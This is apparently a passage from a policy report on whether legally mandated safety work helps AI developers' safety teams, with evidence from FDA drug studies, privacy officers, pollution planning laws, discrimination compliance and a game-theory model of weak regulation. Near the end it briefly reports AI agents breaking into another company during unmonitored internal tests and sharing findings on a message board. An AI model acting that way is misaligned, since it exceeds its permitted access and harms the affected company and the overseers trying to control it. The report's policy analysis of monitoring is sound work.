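When a company requires safety work only under its own rules, a safety manager who wants money has to appeal to what the company said it would do. OpenAI's Superalignment team could appeal to a public promise of a fifth of the company's compute, but reportedly never received close to that amount. When the law requires the work, the manager can also point to what the company will have to pay if it refuses.

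The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used both arrangements. When it approves a drug, it often leaves some safety questions for the manufacturer to study once the drug is on sale. The manufacturer gains little from such a study, because it already has permission to sell and an unwelcome result could hurt sales. Until 2007, the FDA could require these studies only in a few situations, such as when it had approved a drug early on preliminary evidence. Otherwise it relied on companies' written commitments. A law passed that year let it require studies of serious risks and fine companies that fell behind without a good reason.

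In September 2006, drug companies had 1,259 promised studies open and had not yet started 71 percent of them. That percentage overstates how far behind the companies were, because it excludes the studies they had finished and includes some that were not yet due.

Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues avoided this problem by following all 614 studies that the FDA required or companies agreed to do in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54 percent and had not started 20 percent. The rest were under way or delayed.

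The FDA's annual reports allow a more direct comparison between studies the agency required and studies companies agreed to do. In the early 2010s, companies had somewhat more than 80 percent of their open required studies on schedule, and a slightly smaller share of the agreed ones. The gap is in the expected direction but small. It also may not reflect the effect of legal force alone, because the FDA uses its power to require studies for the more serious risks, and those studies may be harder to carry out.

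Weak enforcement may explain part of the small gap. The FDA can fine a company at most $10 million in a single proceeding over late studies, which is less than four days of sales for a drug that sells $1 billion a year, and the agency has been reluctant to impose these fines. It can also withdraw a drug from sale, but patients may need the drug. A regulator of AI models could face the same problem once hospitals and banks depend on a model.

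A legal duty seems to help a safety team's budget most when it has a deadline and a penalty large enough for the finance department to notice. The EU code's requirement of "appropriate" resources has no deadline.

### How much standing safety managers have

Under its own rules, a developer can give its head of safety as much or as little authority as the chief executive likes. When Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied privacy officers, they did not find that detailed laws improved on this.

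The researchers first interviewed American privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. American privacy law was patchy, and the Federal Trade Commission mostly enforced a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices. European countries had more detailed rules about registering databases and obtaining consent. Yet the American officers tended to have more senior posts and more say in product design than their counterparts in France and Spain, who spent much of their time on registrations and other formalities.

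Bamberger and Mulligan argue that the vagueness of the American duty helped privacy officers. A company couldn't look up whether a new product was "unfair", so it needed somebody who could predict how regulators and customers would react. That person had to know about the product early and have access to the executives who could change it. If the duties had been listed in detail, the company could have given the list to a junior lawyer. State laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches also helped, because a privacy officer could show colleagues what had just happened to a competitor.

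Germany complicates this explanation because its privacy officers were influential even though its rules were also detailed. German law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer and protected that officer's independence. Companies also had works councils that took an interest in how employers used staff data. This suggests that detailed rules do less harm when the law also gives someone inside the company protected authority.

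The interviews are limited evidence. The officers had reason to describe their jobs as important, and a sample of leaders leaves out the companies where nobody listened to the privacy officer. Bamberger and Mulligan also measured influence, not whether customers' data was safer. Facebook was subject to the same broad American duty when Cambridge Analytica obtained its users' data.

A broad duty to prevent serious harm could make an AI developer's head of safety valuable in the same way as the privacy officers. But the privacy officers could work out what the Federal Trade Commission would punish by studying years of its settlements, while a head of AI safety has only one untested lawsuit from California and a few months of European enforcement to study.

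### How well the work fits the real risk

A company usually knows its own risks better than a legislator does. Several American states tried to use this knowledge by passing laws, mostly in the early 1990s, that required factories to plan how to reduce their toxic pollution. A factory had to examine where its waste came from and write down ways to produce less, but in most of these states it didn't have to carry out the plan.

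Lori Bennear, an economist at Duke University, tested whether the laws worked by comparing plants in the 14 states that had planning laws with plants elsewhere. She used the annual reports that factories make to the federal government on their releases of toxic chemicals, which covered just over 31,000 plants. Plants subject to the laws cut their releases by about 30 percent more than the others. The difference lasted for about six years after a state passed its law and then faded.

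This result is encouraging for laws like SB 53, which also require a company to write its own plan. The effect faded, which suggests that planning helped managers find cheap improvements they had overlooked, and that these eventually ran out. But the factories reported their own releases and may have changed how they counted them. Bennear also measured pollution by weight, and a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another.

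AI developers have less to gain from planning than the factories did. A factory saves money by wasting less solvent, so even a manager who doesn't care about pollution may carry out the plan. Fixing a gap in its monitors usually adds to a developer's expenses. Developers also have no measure like pounds of waste that outsiders could use to check whether the plan was working.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who also worked at Berkeley, was more pessimistic about what companies do with such freedom. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't specify how employers had to comply. In 1992 Edelman published a study of 346 American organisations that traced when each had created an office or written rules against discrimination. Such offices and rules spread widely, and she argued that many were symbolic compliance. An employer could show its new office to a court or an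 official while its managers went on hiring and promoting much as before.

Courts then made the problem worse. Edelman and several colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to treat the grievance procedures and policies that employers had designed as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked.

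A judge in an AI case could easily count the existence of a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as reasonable care, without asking how often its advice had changed a decision. The EU code has a similar weakness, since a company that has the right four roles on paper is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly.

Offices can still be effective. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to find which diversity measures preceded a rise in the share of women and black employees in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for the result had the broadest effect. Training managers about bias had much less effect by itself. An AI developer could apply this by making one named executive responsible for ensuring that every test has a working monitor, instead of sending all its engineers on a safety course.

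Edelman's findings seem to conflict with Bamberger and Mulligan's, even though both studied vague laws. The most likely explanation is that outsiders could see data breaches more easily than discrimination. A company had to announce a breach, even if its privacy office looked excellent. Discrimination was much harder to see in a single case, so judges relied on checking whether the employer had the right procedures. AI safety resembles the discrimination case except after an accident that becomes public, when it is more like a data breach.

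### A weak rule can lower total safety

A law can also change how much safety work each company leaves to others. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then chooses how much performance and safety to build in. The specialist sees these levels and can raise either before the product goes on sale. The two companies split the revenue in a fixed proportion, and if either pulls out, both earn nothing.

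In the simplest example, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies share equally. Adding x units of safety costs a company x². Performance works the same way and doesn't affect the cost of safety, so it can be ignored.

Without a rule, each company earns 0.5 from each extra unit of safety. The marginal cost of that safety is 2x, where x is the amount the company has already added. Each company stops when this cost reaches 0.5, after adding 0.25, and the product has a safety level of 0.5.

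Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. This looks harmless, because the market already provides 0.5. But if the developer now adds no safety at all, the specialist still has to reach 0.4 in order to sell anything. The developer compares two options:

- adding 0.25 as before earns half of 0.5, minus a cost of 0.0625, which comes to 0.1875
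- adding nothing earns half of 0.4, which is 0.2.

The developer adds nothing, and the specialist does all the safety work. The specialist stops at the 0.4 minimum because going further would cost it more than it earned. The rule has therefore reduced safety by a fifth. Without the rule, the developer would not have chosen to add nothing, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 and the developer would have earned just 0.125. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be without a rule.

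A stricter rule that applies to both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.25 from safety, which is more than either earned with no rule. They couldn't have achieved this with a promise, because once the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist would do better by adding only 0.25, and the developer would expect this. The rule works as a commitment device, meaning it lets each company rely on the other to do its part.

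| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of product | Earnings from safety (developer, specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30, −0.06 |
| Developer must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17, 0.26 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25, 0.25 |

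(In the third row, the specialist stays in business because it earns 0.19 from performance.)

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs have this general quadratic form and each company would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Rules can backfire even if the revenue isn't split equally. The researchers simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies negotiated the split after learning the rule, and some rules still backfired. Weak rules for both companies can also backfire, but a rule for the developer alone never does.

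The result depends on several assumptions. The specialist must be able to replace the developer's safety work, which is plausible for filters that stop a medical chatbot from recommending a wrong dose, but much less so for a model capable of breaking into computers. The regulator must be able to measure safety and enforce the minimum strictly. Customers must be willing to pay for safety. If they weren't, companies would provide none without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't make things worse. The result is therefore more relevant to everyday product safety than to the testing for catastrophic risks that makes up much of mandated safety work.

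The main duties in SB 53 and the EU code's safety chapter fall on developers, so they aren't the kind that backfire in the theoretical model. A similar problem could still arise inside one company. Researchers train an AI model before safety reviewers examine it, so an easy test before release could encourage the researchers to leave safety to the reviewers. This would be worse than in the theoretical model if Mark Chen is right that reviewers can do less to fix a finished AI model.

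The commitment result also resembles Anthropic's complaint about pausing alone. A developer might accept a much stricter rule if it knew the others had to follow it too. The resemblance is loose, because the two companies in the model are business partners, not competitors like frontier developers.

### The case that government rules protect safety staff

A head of safety might ask for $50 million to monitor internal tests in a year without accidents. If the company set the requirement itself, the head of safety has to persuade executives that an accident might happen, and the head of research can reply that a competitor spends half as much. If a law requires the monitors and an outside auditor checks them every year, the head of safety can just tell the executives when the auditor is coming, and they don't have to agree on how likely a disaster is.

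Unlike a company's own pledge, a law also binds its competitors. Anthropic gave up its pledge because it expected other developers to carry on, and no company can solve that problem by binding only itself. Investors make the problem worse because they can move their money to a developer that promises fewer delays. A developer that wants to be careful may therefore be safer, and no less profitable, under a rule that binds everyone.

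Legal duties also remain in force when the people who favour them leave. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost influence when Ilya Sutskever did, and no one else protected the compute it had been promised. A statute would still have applied after he left. If safety staff have a legal right to report a danger to the authorities, their managers also have a reason to listen to them first.

This argument is stronger for possible laws than for most existing ones. SB 53 would not have helped the head of safety in the example get any money for the monitors unless the company had promised them in its own framework. The drug studies also show that companies can leave much of the required work undone when the regulator seldom punishes delay.

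### The case that they turn safety work into paperwork

Few people can test a frontier model well, and every report they write for an official takes time away from testing. If a developer has 40 such people and the equivalent of eight spend the year documenting their work for California, New York, Illinois and the EU, it loses a fifth of its testing time. Hiring lawyers to write the reports doesn't fully solve this, because the lawyers still have to ask the testers what happened.

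The multitask model suggests that the loss could be larger. Officials can easily check whether a report arrived on time, but not whether a tester followed up an odd result, so a company that fears fines will reward punctual reporting. Its executives may also start to treat the legal minimum as enough, and refuse requests for more compute for safety testing on the grounds that the company already complies.

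Laws also change slowly. OpenAI introduced its blocking alignment evaluation and its 30-minute rule for alarms within months of the Hugging Face breach. Legislators writing a bill in 2025 would probably not have thought of either measure. If they had written detailed rules for the dangers they knew about, safety staff might have spent the summer of 2026 documenting tests for those dangers while agents shared findings on a message board, which the rules might not have covered.

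Supporters of regulation can reply that OpenAI made these changes only after its agents had broken into another company, and that the same freedom had allowed it to run the tests without monitors. They can also point out that some paperwork, such as a list of which internal tests had working monitors, is easy for a careful company to produce and awkward only for a careless one.
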